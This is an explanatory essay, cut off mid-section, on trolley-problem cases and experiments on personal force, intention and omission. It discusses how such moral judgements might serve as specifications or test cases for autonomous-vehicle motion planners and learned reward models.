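# Human moral judgements about harm caused by action as test cases for autonomous vehicles and learned planners

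## The trolley cases, how a vehicle chooses a path, and what a test case is

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may kill one person to save several. In its usual form, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. People tend to approve of turning it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but are much less willing to approve of pushing someone off a bridge to stop it, although each act kills one person and saves five. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what could justify the difference, and psychologists have measured it since the 1990s. Psychologists call any choice in which harming one person prevents greater harm to others a sacrificial dilemma.

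Autonomous vehicles gave the trolley problem a practical side. Software chooses a self-driving car's path, and in an unavoidable crash that path may determine whom the car hits. *Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016), a psychologist's account of the experiments, lists the design and regulation of self-driving cars among the real problems to which a principle drawn from trolley cases might apply. Whether such a principle does apply depends partly on what philosophers designed the cases to show and partly on what kind of decision the software makes.

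### Where the cases come from

The trolley case comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). The paper examines the doctrine of double effect, a principle Catholic writers relied on, under which causing harm as a side effect can be permissible where causing the same harm as a means is not. It compares two cases. In one, rioters hold five hostages, and a judge can save them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and a single man on the other. Most of us say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the judge.

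Under the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because the judge needs the innocent man to die and the driver does not. Foot illustrated this by supposing that the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and clung on while the tram went by. The driver would not then kill him, but if the condemned man survived the hanging, the judge would have to kill him some other way.

Foot still came to reject the explanation because of another case. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but doing so releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect that helps no one, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Foot argued instead that negative duties not to injure people are generally stricter than positive duties to help them. The tram driver has a negative duty to everyone on both tracks, so he should do the least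 injury he can, whereas the judge and the hospital would be injuring one person to help others.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in a 1976 paper that argued against Foot's solution. As Lillehammer recounts in *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson replaced the driver with a passenger who had not set the trolley moving. A passenger who does nothing lets five people die but does not kill them. On Foot's account, turning the trolley would therefore mean injuring one person to aid five, so he ought to leave the controls alone. Thomson thought it was permissible for him to turn it. The same paper introduced the man on the footbridge. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the passenger with a bystander, and experimenters have used the driver, bystander and footbridge cases ever since.

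- **Switch case.** A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can divert it to a side track, where it kills one. Thomson used the case against the claim that killing one is always worse than letting five die: the bystander would be killing one, and she thought he may.
- **Footbridge case.** The only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, which kills him and saves five. Everybody she asked said no. The case shows that the count of deaths cannot be the whole story, and that *how* the agent saves the five matters.
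- **Loop case.** The side track circles back towards the five, and the body of the one man on it stops the trolley. Thomson aimed this at the idea that the wrong lies in using a person.

Thomson's argument from the Loop case relies on a test for "using". An agent uses the one to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had the one vanished just beforehand. A surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor to get organs for five patients meets this condition. So does the person who diverts the trolley in the Loop case, since without a body on the track the trolley would roll round and hit the five. But Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track makes a major moral difference. She concluded that the agent may turn the trolley there too, and that "using" cannot be what separates the permissible cases from the rest.

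Thomson's own answer in 1985 had two conditions. The agent must redirect something that already threatens the five so that it threatens the one instead, and the means of doing so must not themselves infringe a right of the one. Turning a trolley infringes nobody's rights, but shoving a man infringes his even if he lands unhurt. *Diversion* means redirecting an existing threat from some people to others, as opposed to starting a new one. A university handout, *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), retells two cases from the 1976 paper. In one, a president deflects a nuclear missile from New York onto the smaller city of Worcester. In the other, a president can save New York only by launching a missile of his own at Worcester. The first act seems permissible and the second does not, although both destroy Worcester.

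### Three distinctions that people run together

Action and omission come first because they are the easiest to misuse. A bystander who throws the switch acts, and one who leaves it alone omits to act. Psychologists speak of omission bias when people judge harm caused by action to be worse than equal or greater harm caused by failing to act. Omission bias may well explain why some people would leave the switch alone, but it cannot explain why the same person approves of throwing the switch and condemns the push, since both are actions. An omission can also do more than allow something to happen. Foot remarked that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance, and Thomson made a similar point about the trolley driver, who kills the five by "just sitting there, doing nothing".

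Harm is a means if the agent's plan depends on it, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan would work without it. This distinction is separate from the one between action and omission. In one of Foot's examples, somebody lets a beggar starve because medical research needs bodies, so the death is a means even though it results from an omission.

The 2009 paper that Greene wrote with Fiery Cushman and others, and which he reprints, defines personal force as force on the victim that comes directly from the agent's muscles. Pushing a man with your hands or a pole counts. Shooting him does not, because an explosion drives the bullet, and neither does using a lever to drop him through a trapdoor, because gravity moves him. These last two kinds of harm are mechanical. Thomson had already tried removing the shove from the Footbridge case. In her version the man is leaning on a low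 handrail, and you need only wobble it to make him fall. She thought this was no better than pushing him. The experiments suggest that ordinary judgements on this point are less steady than hers.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) points out that Switch and Footbridge differ in two of these respects at once. In Footbridge, the death is a means and the agent also uses personal force. A difference between people's answers to the two cases therefore doesn't show which feature caused it. The Loop and trapdoor versions are useful because they separate the two features.

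| Case | If the agent does nothing | What kills the one | Role of the death | Personal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | He drives into five | The existing threat | Side effect | No |
| Switch | He fails to save five | The existing threat | Side effect | No |
| Loop | He fails to save five | The existing threat | Means, by the vanishing test | No |
| Footbridge | He fails to save five | The existing threat | Means | Yes |
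| Footbridge with trapdoor | He fails to save five | The existing threat | Means | No |
| Hospital gas | He fails to save five | A new threat | Side effect | No |

The entry for the Loop case is somewhat uncertain. Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to decide whether the man's death is intended or only foreseen.

### How a vehicle picks a path

A motion planner is the part of a vehicle's software that picks the path and speed for the next few seconds. Designs vary, but a common one follows these steps.

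1. **Perceive.** Cameras, radar and laser scanners feed software that estimates what is around the car, where each thing is and how fast it is moving.
2. **Predict.** The software projects those objects forward. *AutonoVi* (2017), a research planner, simply assumes that a neighbouring vehicle will follow its lane at its current speed and acceleration.
3. **Generate candidates.** A car could follow endlessly many paths, and working out the exact limits of the safe ones takes too long. Many planners therefore draw a sample. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which random sampling proposes pieces of path and a separate routine checks whether each is free of collisions.
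4. **Score.** A cost function, as *A Survey on the Integration of Machine Learning with Sampling-based Motion Planning* (2022) defines it, takes a path and returns a number. Designers can make the number rise with journey time, hard braking or closeness to other road users.
5. **Choose, move a little, and start again.** The planner takes the cheapest acceptable path but follows only the beginning of it. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), each round shifts the last best plan forward by one step, samples new plans around it, simulates them all, picks the best of those it predicts to be safe, and applies only its first control. On the road this happens many times a second.

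The planner treats staying in lane as one candidate path among others, so this loop has no equivalent of the bystander's choice between pulling the switch and doing nothing. *AutonoVi* always includes the fastest collision-free speed along the centre of the lane among its candidates, then compares it with the swerves using a cost function. If the designers want the planner to treat swerving into someone as worse than running straight into someone, they have to write that in.

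They also have to decide what happens when every path is bad. *AutonoVi* throws out candidates that break its constraints before it compares the rest, which works as long as something remains. But a moving car has momentum, and *KRAFT* (2024), another research planner, has to guard against "inevitable collision states": situations from which every available path ends in a crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet. A planner that only rejects collisions has no basis for choosing there. It needs a way to rank them, and the obvious candidate is expected harm, the sum over possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times the harm it would do:

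expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

If the man in Foot's tunnel has a one-in-four chance of reaching his foothold, steering towards him causes 0.75 expected deaths rather than one. Foot set such uncertainty aside to isolate the principle, though she granted that real life hardly ever offers the certainties philosophers postulate. A planner has to account for the uncertainty because it has only estimates to work with.

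A learned planner gets its choices from training on data or feedback, not from rules written by hand. It might imitate recordings of human drivers, or practise in simulation and receive a numerical reward for good driving. Someone has to supply the reward, and one way is a reward model: people compare pairs of actions, a model learns from their answers to score actions, and its scores then train the planner. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) does this for crash scenes with three possible actions, using the comparisons of two annotators. Its reward model is of the Bradley-Terry type, which in its standard form links scores to choices like this:

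P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two actions. If the scores are equal, people should choose each action half the time, and the wider the gap, the more reliably they should prefer the higher-scoring action. With a hand-written cost function, an engineer can look up the penalty for striking a pedestrian. Nobody writes such a penalty into a planner trained this way, so the surest way to learn how it trades one harm against another is to test it in different situations and observe what it does.

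### A road case

Suppose a self-driving car comes round a bend and there are five people in its lane, too close for it to stop in time. One person is standing on the shoulder. The car can brake and stay in its lane, hitting the five, or brake and steer onto the shoulder, hitting the one. The passengers are safe either way, and none of the six people outside the car did anything wrong.

Now the variant. The shoulder ends at a barrier that will guide the car back into the lane before it reaches the five. Striking the one person is what slows the car enough to stop short of them. Had that person not been there, steering onto the shoulder would have saved nobody. (A human body would barely slow a car, so the variant is about as realistic as the looped track it copies.)

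The death is a side effect in the plain version, as in Switch, and a means in the variant, as in Loop. Footbridge has no counterpart, because a car cannot apply personal force, which Greene and his colleagues defined as force generated by the agent's own muscles. The plain version also differs from Switch, because the bystander has no part in the danger until he touches the switch, whereas the car is already driving at the five. This makes the car closer to Foot's tram driver, who had to choose between two injuries that he himself would cause.

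### What a judgement can be used for

If a survey found that most people favoured steering onto the shoulder in the plain case, but noticeably fewer did in the variant, an engineer could do three different things with that result.

She could treat it as a specification and fit the planner's rule to it, as *The Ethical Decision Head* does with its annotators' choices. This use places the strictest requirements on the judgements, which have to be right, or at least fit to act on, and have to cover enough situations for the rule to extend sensibly to new ones. If people consistently make a mistake, the rule will include it too.

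She could instead build the rule from something else, such as traffic law or expected harm, and use the judgement as a test. A test case is a described situation with an agreed right answer, or a right ordering of answers, used to check a decision rule. If the same deaths are at stake in both versions, a rule that minimises expected deaths steers onto the shoulder both times and scores the two swerves equally. It agrees with the majority about the plain case but fails to reproduce the ordering. The test is informative only if the rule was not fitted to the same answers, since a rule fitted to them would pass for that reason alone.

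Philosophers disagree even about the Switch case, the least disputed of the three. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reports that by 2008 Thomson, who had made the case famous, thought people had been wrong to find turning the trolley permissible. Her argument, as an Oxford University Press summary gives it, adds a third option: the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to die for the five. But if he is unwilling to do so, he may not make the man on the side track die instead, and sacrificing that man is no more acceptable when the bystander cannot sacrifice himself. Many philosophers still disagree with her, so an engineer who marks a planner wrong for leaving the five to die is taking a side in that dispute.

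The remaining use of these judgements is to warn how the public will react. A judgement can do this even if it is incorrect, as long as it predicts what people will think when they read about the crash. It therefore matters a great deal who took the survey and whether hypothetical answers match reactions to real events. Greene separates the descriptive trolley problem of why people judge as they do from the normative problem of when we ought to approve of such trade-offs. Only the descriptive problem has to be answered to give this warning. A manufacturer could learn from the survey that the variant would cause more outrage than the plain case and still have no reason to think the outrage is justified.

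## Experiments on pushing, diverting and failing to act

An engineer who wants to use people's trolley judgements needs to know which features of a case influence those judgements. Comparing Switch with Footbridge can't show this, because the two cases differ in too many ways. Since 2001 psychologists have tried to separate the differences using vignettes, short written cases that ideally differ in a single detail. Different people read different versions, and the researchers compare their answers.

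### Personal and impersonal harm

With four co-authors, Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, gave people 60 short dilemmas to read inside a brain scanner. Some had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take the bus or the train. Two coders sorted the rest. They called a dilemma "personal" if the proposed act met all of these conditions:

- it could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm;
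- the harm would fall on a particular person or group;
- the harm would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else.

The "personal" dilemmas included pushing the man off the footbridge and taking one patient's organs to save five. Every other moral dilemma was "impersonal", including turning the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

Greene's idea was that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional response, and that this response, which the switch provokes much less, explains the different answers. If so, brain areas linked to emotion should be busier during personal dilemmas. People who approve of a personal harm should also be slow to say so, since they have to answer against their own first reaction. (He compared this to the Stroop task, in which people struggle to say "green" when they see the word "red" in green ink.)

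Nine undergraduates took part in each of two experiments, and the results seemed to support both predictions. Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active for the personal dilemmas. In the second experiment, the students took longer to call a personal harm "appropriate" than "inappropriate", and there was no such gap for the other dilemmas.

*A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) re-examined the original data and found that a small number of dilemmas had produced the whole reaction-time effect. The reanalysis mainly excluded dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the act. In these cases, someone does a terrible thing to another person for no good reason, and almost everyone quickly disapproved, which lowered the average time for disapproval. In the dilemmas with a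 real conflict, approving took no longer than disapproving.

Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, conceded the point and called the effect an artifact. He said a colleague, Liane Young, had already shown him much the same thing. But he argued that his critics had conflated the dual-process theory with the personal/impersonal distinction. The theory holds that automatic emotion drives disapproval of killing one person to save several, while slower, controlled thinking drives approval. The distinction was only a guess about which features trigger the emotion, and he had expected to replace it.

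He pointed to newer evidence for the theory itself. In a 2008 experiment, a distracting task slowed people down when they approved of a sacrifice but not when they disapproved. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which impairs emotional responses, approved about five times as often as healthy people did. These results are decent evidence that emotion influences the footbridge answer, but they are of little use to an engineer who wants to know which features of the situation trigger the emotion. The 2001 study couldn't isolate those features, because its definition of "personal" combined several features and the two groups of stories differed in many other ways.

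*In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) avoided comparing mismatched stories by using two endings for each of 24 scenarios, with lengths that differed by at most two words. In one ending the agent kills fairly directly, and in the other something in the surroundings causes the death. Each person read only one of the two endings. Averaged over all the conditions, 35 Princeton students approved of the direct killing about 55% of the time and the indirect one about 65% of the time, and 41 students in Hong Kong leaned the same way.

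So directness changed approval by ten points, much less than the difference people report between Switch and Footbridge. Two other factors had larger effects in the same answers. Approval rose by about 18 points if the victim was going to die anyway, and by about 14 if the sacrifice would save the agent as well as others. Both situations could easily arise in a crash with passengers on board.

### Four ways off the footbridge

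In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) split the vague term "direct" into three possible components: being near the victim, touching him, and using personal force on him. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and paid them three dollars each to read one story with a diagram.

In the story, a workman with a large, heavy backpack stands on a footbridge between a runaway trolley and five other workmen. A bystander called Joe can stop the trolley by sending the workman down onto the tracks. Joe can't stop it by jumping himself because he is too light, and there is no time to get the backpack off the workman. The versions differ only in how Joe gets the workman onto the tracks.

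| How Joe does it | Readers | Near the victim | Touches him | Personal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes with his hands | 154 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes with a pole | 72 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor from a switch beside the victim | 160 | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trapdoor from a distant switch | 82 | No | No | No |

Neighbouring rows differ in only one column. Participants rated how morally acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. Their ratings did not differ significantly between pushing with hands and pushing with a pole (p = .23), or between a near and a distant switch (p = .74). They did judge pushing with the pole to be worse than using the trapdoor (p = .006). This suggests that people object to the push because it involves personal force, meaning force from the agent's own muscles. Cushman had earlier reported an effect of physical contact, which he and his co-authors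 now also attribute to personal force.

The size of the effect was d = 0.40, meaning that the average ratings for pole and trapdoor were 0.4 standard deviations apart. That's a modest gap. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve, and you pick one reader of each version at random, the trapdoor reader will be the more lenient one about 61% of the time. A coin would get you 50%. (The groups in the table add up to 468 people, though the authors give a total of 620. The missing 152 is exactly the size of the Loop group in their later experiment, so they may have counted those people here.)

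The same team used a speedboat scenario to test whether the result held beyond footbridge cases. Five swimmers are drowning, and the boat can reach them in time only if it sheds the weight of a passenger who can't swim. Ninety-one unpaid volunteers read one of three versions online and rated the act from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). The average rating was 2.28 when the agent pushed the passenger out by hand, 2.33 when he used an oar, and 3.3 when he accelerated hard so that the passenger tumbled off the back. Contact again made no difference, but the effect of force was larger than in the footbridge cases (d = 0.69).

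The accelerating boat case is as close as these experiments come to a motor vehicle killing someone. People judged the act less harshly when it took no muscular force, but their rating of 3.3 was still on the forbidden side of "permissible". An engineer therefore can't conclude that people will accept a harm just because nobody used physical force to cause it.

The finding about distance is less secure than the one about force, because it rests on one comparison in one story and newer work suggests the opposite. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* covers experiments by Federica Alfeo and colleagues, who tried to separate the effect of closeness to the victim from that of the type of action. They concluded that distance has an effect of its own.

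### When force matters

Every version of the footbridge story uses the workman's body to stop the trolley. Perhaps force bothers people only when the harm is intended. To test this, Greene and colleagues gave 366 new readers one of four stories, which covered each combination of force and intention.

Two of the stories involved no personal force. In the Loop case, the man's body stops the trolley. In a version of Loop, a heavy weight on the track behind the man stops the trolley, and his death is a side effect. In the remaining two stories, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in his way. In one, Joe collides with the man and knocks him off as a side effect of running across. In the other, he deliberately shoves him aside.

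Only the deliberate shove stood out. Readers rated it lower than each of the other three stories, and those three did not differ significantly from one another. The collision is the surprising one. Joe's body slams into the man and sends him to his death, and readers minded that no more than they minded a switch. In the authors' terms, force and intention interact: each matters mainly in the presence of the other. (One figure here can't be right. They report no overall effect of force, with F = 4.85 and p = .29, but an F of 4.85 in a sample this size gives a p of about .03. The interaction, at p = .006, doesn't depend on it.)

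It is debatable whether the shove is a case of intended harm. Joe needs the man out of his way, not dead, and would do just as well if the footbridge were empty, so by Thomson's vanishing test he isn't using the man. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that it may explain why the shove was rated about 5 out of 9, no worse than the trapdoor in their first experiment, even though the trapdoor involves no force.

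Greene and colleagues then tested the idea on existing data. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had tested three principles: harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and harm with physical contact is worse than harm without it. Greene and colleagues took the 19 dilemmas from that study in which the agent acts, re-sorted them by personal force instead of contact, and averaged the ratings, using the seven-point scale from the speedboat story.

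| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 (5 dilemmas) | 2.92 (3 dilemmas) |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 (6 dilemmas) | 4.53 (5 dilemmas) |

Where the harm is a means, adding force costs 0.66 points. Where it is a side effect, adding force costs nothing, and the average even rises by 0.28, though that rise could be chance. The difference between the two changes is the interaction:

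(3.58 − 2.92) − (4.25 − 4.53) = 0.94

That fits the four stories well. But in the left-hand column, intention mattered in these 19 dilemmas even without any personal force (p = .02), which it hadn't in the Loop stories. The column's two averages fall on either side of 4, the point marked "permissible".

Only the left-hand column applies to a car. In a variant of the road case, hitting the person on the shoulder is what stops the car. We would expect people to rate this variant about two-thirds of a point lower than the original if the 19 dilemmas are the better guide, and the same as the original if the Loop stories are. Greene later described the 2009 findings as an approximate solution to the puzzle of why people judge as they do, and they are least exact for the cases that apply to vehicles.

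### Loop and the "heavy object"

The disagreement over Loop goes back further. If people follow the doctrine of double effect, they should judge Loop more harshly than the version with the weight behind the man. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested this principle on a large web sample in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, and participants did judge Loop less acceptable. John Mikhail, a co-author, had reported the same difference in his doctoral thesis in 2000.

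The two stories describe the man differently, which complicates the comparison. In the version with the weight, readers learn that there is a heavy object on the side track and that one man is standing in front of it. In Loop, they learn that there is a heavy object on the side track, and then that "the heavy object is 1 man". Calling a person a heavy object sounds callous and may put readers off a plan they would otherwise accept. Either this wording or the role of the man's death could therefore have affected the ratings. Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich made this objection in 2007, in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, and themselves found no difference between the two cases. Greene and colleagues accepted this explanation, and their own Loop stories also produced no significant difference.

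Greene and colleagues found no difference between Loop and the version with the weight, which is good evidence against a large difference but poor evidence against a small one. They had 152 readers for Loop and 74 for the other version. For groups of that size, a standard calculation gives less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) at the usual 5% threshold, and about a four-in-five chance of detecting one as big as the effect of the pole (d = 0.4). Greene and colleagues claim 97% power for the small effect, but they count even a very weak trend in the right direction (p < .95) as a detection.

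The most likely reading of this and the 19 dilemmas is that people care somewhat whether a harm is a means when nobody is pushed, but much less than the footbridge case suggests. A test case that requires a planner to rank the variant below the plain swerve would rely on the weaker evidence in this literature.

When Cushman and colleagues asked people to explain their moral judgements, they generally cited action and physical contact, but not intention. Public interviews about what rules a car should follow may therefore miss intention, even though it affects how the same people judge particular cases.

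### Moving the threat or moving the victim

Waldmann and Dieterich thought people judge trolley cases by focusing on where the agent intervenes. In Switch he redirects the threat, whereas in Footbridge he moves the victim into its path.

*Your Money or Your Life* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2013) describes an earlier comparison of two hospital cases. In both, a virus that causes paraplegia threatens four patients. In one case, a person can redirect the virus through the ventilation system into a room with one patient. In the other, one patient's bone marrow could save the four, but the procedure would leave that patient paraplegic. People rated whether the person should act on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 6 ("definitely yes"). The average rating was 4.0 for redirecting the virus and 2.1 for taking the marrow.

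The gap is large, but these two cases, like Switch and Footbridge, differ in several ways at once. Taking someone's marrow is an intervention on the victim, but it also uses his body, introduces a new source of harm and is an operation he hasn't agreed to. The case in which Joe knocks a man off the narrow footbridge is a better test. Joe changes the victim's path rather than the trolley's, yet readers objected to this no more than to turning the trolley. Greene and colleagues took that as evidence against the theory, but allowed that Waldmann and Dieterich may have meant it to cover only intended interventions. If so, the result doesn't count against the theory, because Joe doesn't intend the collision.

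A car that swerves is redirecting a threat, namely itself, and it cannot move a pedestrian into the path of something else. Their account therefore predicts that every path a planner can choose, including the one in the variant, would count as a Switch case.

### Failing to act

Most of the experiments so far compare one action with another. The classic work on omissions is *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991) by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron. They wrote pairs of stories in which somebody wants a bad outcome and gets it, either by acting or by failing to act. In the best-known pair, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. The motive and the result are the same in both versions, but many people judged the recommendation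 to be worse. These people also tended to say that keeping quiet didn't cause the illness. Cushman and colleagues later built the same contrast into their own dilemmas.

Spranca and his co-authors traced omission bias to features that usually go along with omissions, such as the person not moving and the harm happening even if he had been somewhere else. Both features are present when a bystander leaves the switch alone, but neither is present when a car stays in its lane and hits five people, because the car is moving and the five would be safe if it had been somewhere else. This gives some reason to expect a weaker bias towards staying in lane than towards leaving a switch alone, although these experiments don't test it.

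The bias also depends on how the question is asked. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) found that when people judged options side by side, their answers were affected by the total harm but not by whether the harm was done or allowed.

Most people who see Switch and Footbridge separately favour the switch and oppose the push. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, showed participants both cases together, which seemed to make them want to be consistent. Participants gave up the distinction between intended and incidental harm, and either favoured acting in both cases or rejected it in both.

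This is a problem for anyone who wants to use an *ordering* as a test case. The ranking "Switch is better than Footbridge" comes largely from comparing groups of people who each saw one story, and many people who see both stories wouldn't agree with it. Which answers a planner should match depends on its purpose. The separate judgements are probably the right ones for predicting how the public will react to news of a crash, because people will hear about one crash at a time. The joint judgements seem better for finding a rule people would endorse on reflection, but people who judge both stories split into two camps.

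### Harms short of death

Nearly all of these stories end in a death, but most road crashes that hurt anyone cause injuries rather than deaths. Gold and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds when the harm is less severe. They moved the trolley into a mine and had 546 volunteers each read one of ten versions online. In some versions, a visitor can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five miners to one. In others, he can push a large miner off a bridge to stop it. Depending on the version, the five face death, the loss of their legs, broken legs, or bruises bad enough to keep them in bed for weeks. In the mildest version, the trolley threatens only rucksacks with phones and laptops inside. The harm to the one always matches the harm the five would have suffered.

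Emotional and financial harm were hard to fit into the mine scenario, so a second study used a sauna in Finland. A faulty surveillance camera is about to show five naked bathers on the internet. Peter can switch the feed to another sauna with one bather in it, or push a sixth person in front of the lens. Depending on the version, each person exposed would lose a job, lose a £10,000 contract, suffer great distress or be killed by religious extremists. The paper's breakdown by gender gives 428 participants, but the paper gives 386 elsewhere.

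| Harm to each person | Diverting is not morally wrong | Pushing is not morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mine: death | 85% | 18% |
| Mine: loss of legs | 86% | 23% |
| Mine: broken legs | 89% | 28% |
| Mine: severe bruising | 83% | 14% |
| Mine: crushed belongings | 92% | 70% |
| Sauna: death | 64% | 20% |
| Sauna: loss of job | 70% | 43% |
| Sauna: loss of £10,000 | 78% | 33% |
| Sauna: emotional distress | 50% | 22% |

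People judged pushing and diverting differently for every kind of harm. Oddly, the severity of an injury mattered little. People were no more willing to see Peter push a man who would then spend a few weeks in bed than one who would die. Their objection weakened a lot, but didn't vanish, when he pushed a rucksack instead, which suggests that it has to do with treating a person in that way. The objection nearly vanished in an earlier experiment by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon, which Gold and colleagues also describe, where 92% of people said it was all right for a child to throw one teacup to save five.

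The setting also matters. Diverting death got 85% in the mine and 64% in the sauna, though both cases traded one life for five. A designer who fitted a rule to the mine story would get a noticeably different rule than one who fitted it to the sauna story.

The studies also didn't ask participants to compare harms of different severity, which is the comparison a planner most needs. In every version the one person suffers the same harm as each of the five, so nobody had to weigh one death against five broken legs. Expected harm can't be calculated without knowing how much weight to give each kind of harm, and these answers don't supply those weights. The closest result in the paper comes from an extreme case. Mikhail asked whether a bystander may divert a train onto a man to save five million dollars' worth of railway equipment, and no participant said yes.

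### What the stories settle in advance

Vignettes are good at showing what causes a change in judgement. If participants are randomly assigned to read about either the pole or the trapdoor, and the two texts differ in no other way that matters, then the difference in ratings must come from personal force. Recordings of real crashes could never isolate one factor so cleanly, because no two crashes differ in only one respect. Vignettes have to be worded carefully, as the "heavy object" example shows.

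The writer gets this control by stipulating everything else. The trolley will certainly kill the five, the workman and his backpack are heavy enough to stop it, and Joe knows all this and has exactly two options.

Greene and colleagues told participants that the stories might be unrealistic and asked them to suspend disbelief. In the footbridge experiment, 31 out of 664 said they couldn't or wouldn't, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The researchers worried more about participants who thought they had suspended disbelief but were judging a more realistic scene, in which the man's body doesn't stop the trolley and pushing him only adds a sixth death. So after the moral question, they asked everyone how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that in real life things would turn out as described, worse than described, or better.

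The more readers expected things to turn out worse, the less acceptable they found the act (p = .02 in the footbridge experiment and p < .0001 in the experiment with the four stories). The effects of force and intention held up after the researchers adjusted for these expectations, so disbelief can't fully explain them. But the researchers acknowledge that the adjustment has limits. People gave their estimates after they had judged Joe, and someone who has just condemned the push may decide that it wouldn't have worked anyway.

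The facts included in a story can also affect people's judgements. Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes experiments in which Petko Kusev and colleagues spelled out every consequence of every option in the story and the question. People became more willing to sacrifice the one person, so the standard wordings leave some readers to fill gaps themselves. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) takes up an older, more general doubt about whether judgements of such strange and unfamiliar situations are a sound basis for any theory.

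For a motion planner, the most serious of these simplifications is that the stories treat outcomes as certain. Joe's push always works, and the miner on the side track never jumps clear. Greene and colleagues measured what people believed about the odds, but neither they nor Gold and colleagues varied the odds in the stories. An engineer therefore can't learn from the ratings how people would compare a certain death in the lane with a one-in-four chance of a death on the shoulder.

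## Surveys of the same cases in many countries

A test case needs an answer that most people share. The experiments on force and intention couldn't show whether most people share the answers they found, because most of the participants were Western, and many were students or passers-by. Since then, two very large projects have each surveyed people in more than 40 countries about the trolley cases.

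### The same order in 42 countries

The larger project used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should hit. In June 2017 the site added a "Classic" mode with the three trolley cases, Switch, Loop and Footbridge. Visitors saw them in random order, with a picture of each outcome and the question "What should the man in blue do?" Awad and colleagues analysed 70,000 responses from the mode's first 20 months. They included only people who answered all three cases, and only countries with at least 200 such people.

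On average across the 42 countries, 81% of respondents chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

For a car, the important step is the one from Switch to Loop, because it matches the step from the plain road case to the variant. Earlier experiments disagreed about that step. The website's text avoids the troublesome "heavy object" wording and simply says that the boxcar will hit the one person "and grind to a halt". People still preferred Switch, so the difference is probably real, but it is only nine points. It also looks much the same everywhere: the countries with the most participants had similar gaps. (The paper puts the gap at about 0.10 on Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two percentages. But 81% and 72% give an h of 0.21, so the 0.10 may be the plain difference in proportions.)

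The gap between Loop and Footbridge is about twice as large and, unlike the smaller gap, varied more among countries with more participants. Differences due to chance should shrink as samples grow, so this pattern suggests that culture affects how people feel about the push.

Many Labs 2 (2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments at many sites, had already found roughly this pattern. According to Awad and colleagues' summary, people significantly preferred Switch to Loop in 11 of its 19 countries. Six more countries leaned the same way and two leaned the other way, but the samples in those two were small, with a median of 39 people per case. If the true gap is nine points and 39 different people answer each case, the results will come out in the wrong order about one time in six, so the two exceptions are weak evidence against a shared order. The larger gap between Loop and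 Footbridge was significant in 16 of the 19 countries.

Many individuals may not share the order found in these averages. In a country that matched the 42-country figures exactly, 81% of people would choose to act in Switch and 72% in Loop. Those figures add up to 153%, so at least 53% of people must have chosen to act in both. The same calculation shows that at least 32% chose to act in both Switch and Footbridge. A planner that swerved in both versions of the road case would not reproduce the order of the averages, but it would do what more than half of these people chose in the matching trolley cases.

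### Repeating the force experiments

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2009 experiments on personal force and intention. Laboratories in 45 countries recruited the participants, and 27,502 people finished the survey. Each rated one trolley story and then one speedboat story of the same type, on a nine-point scale. The researchers sorted the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters from an earlier survey of moral preferences.

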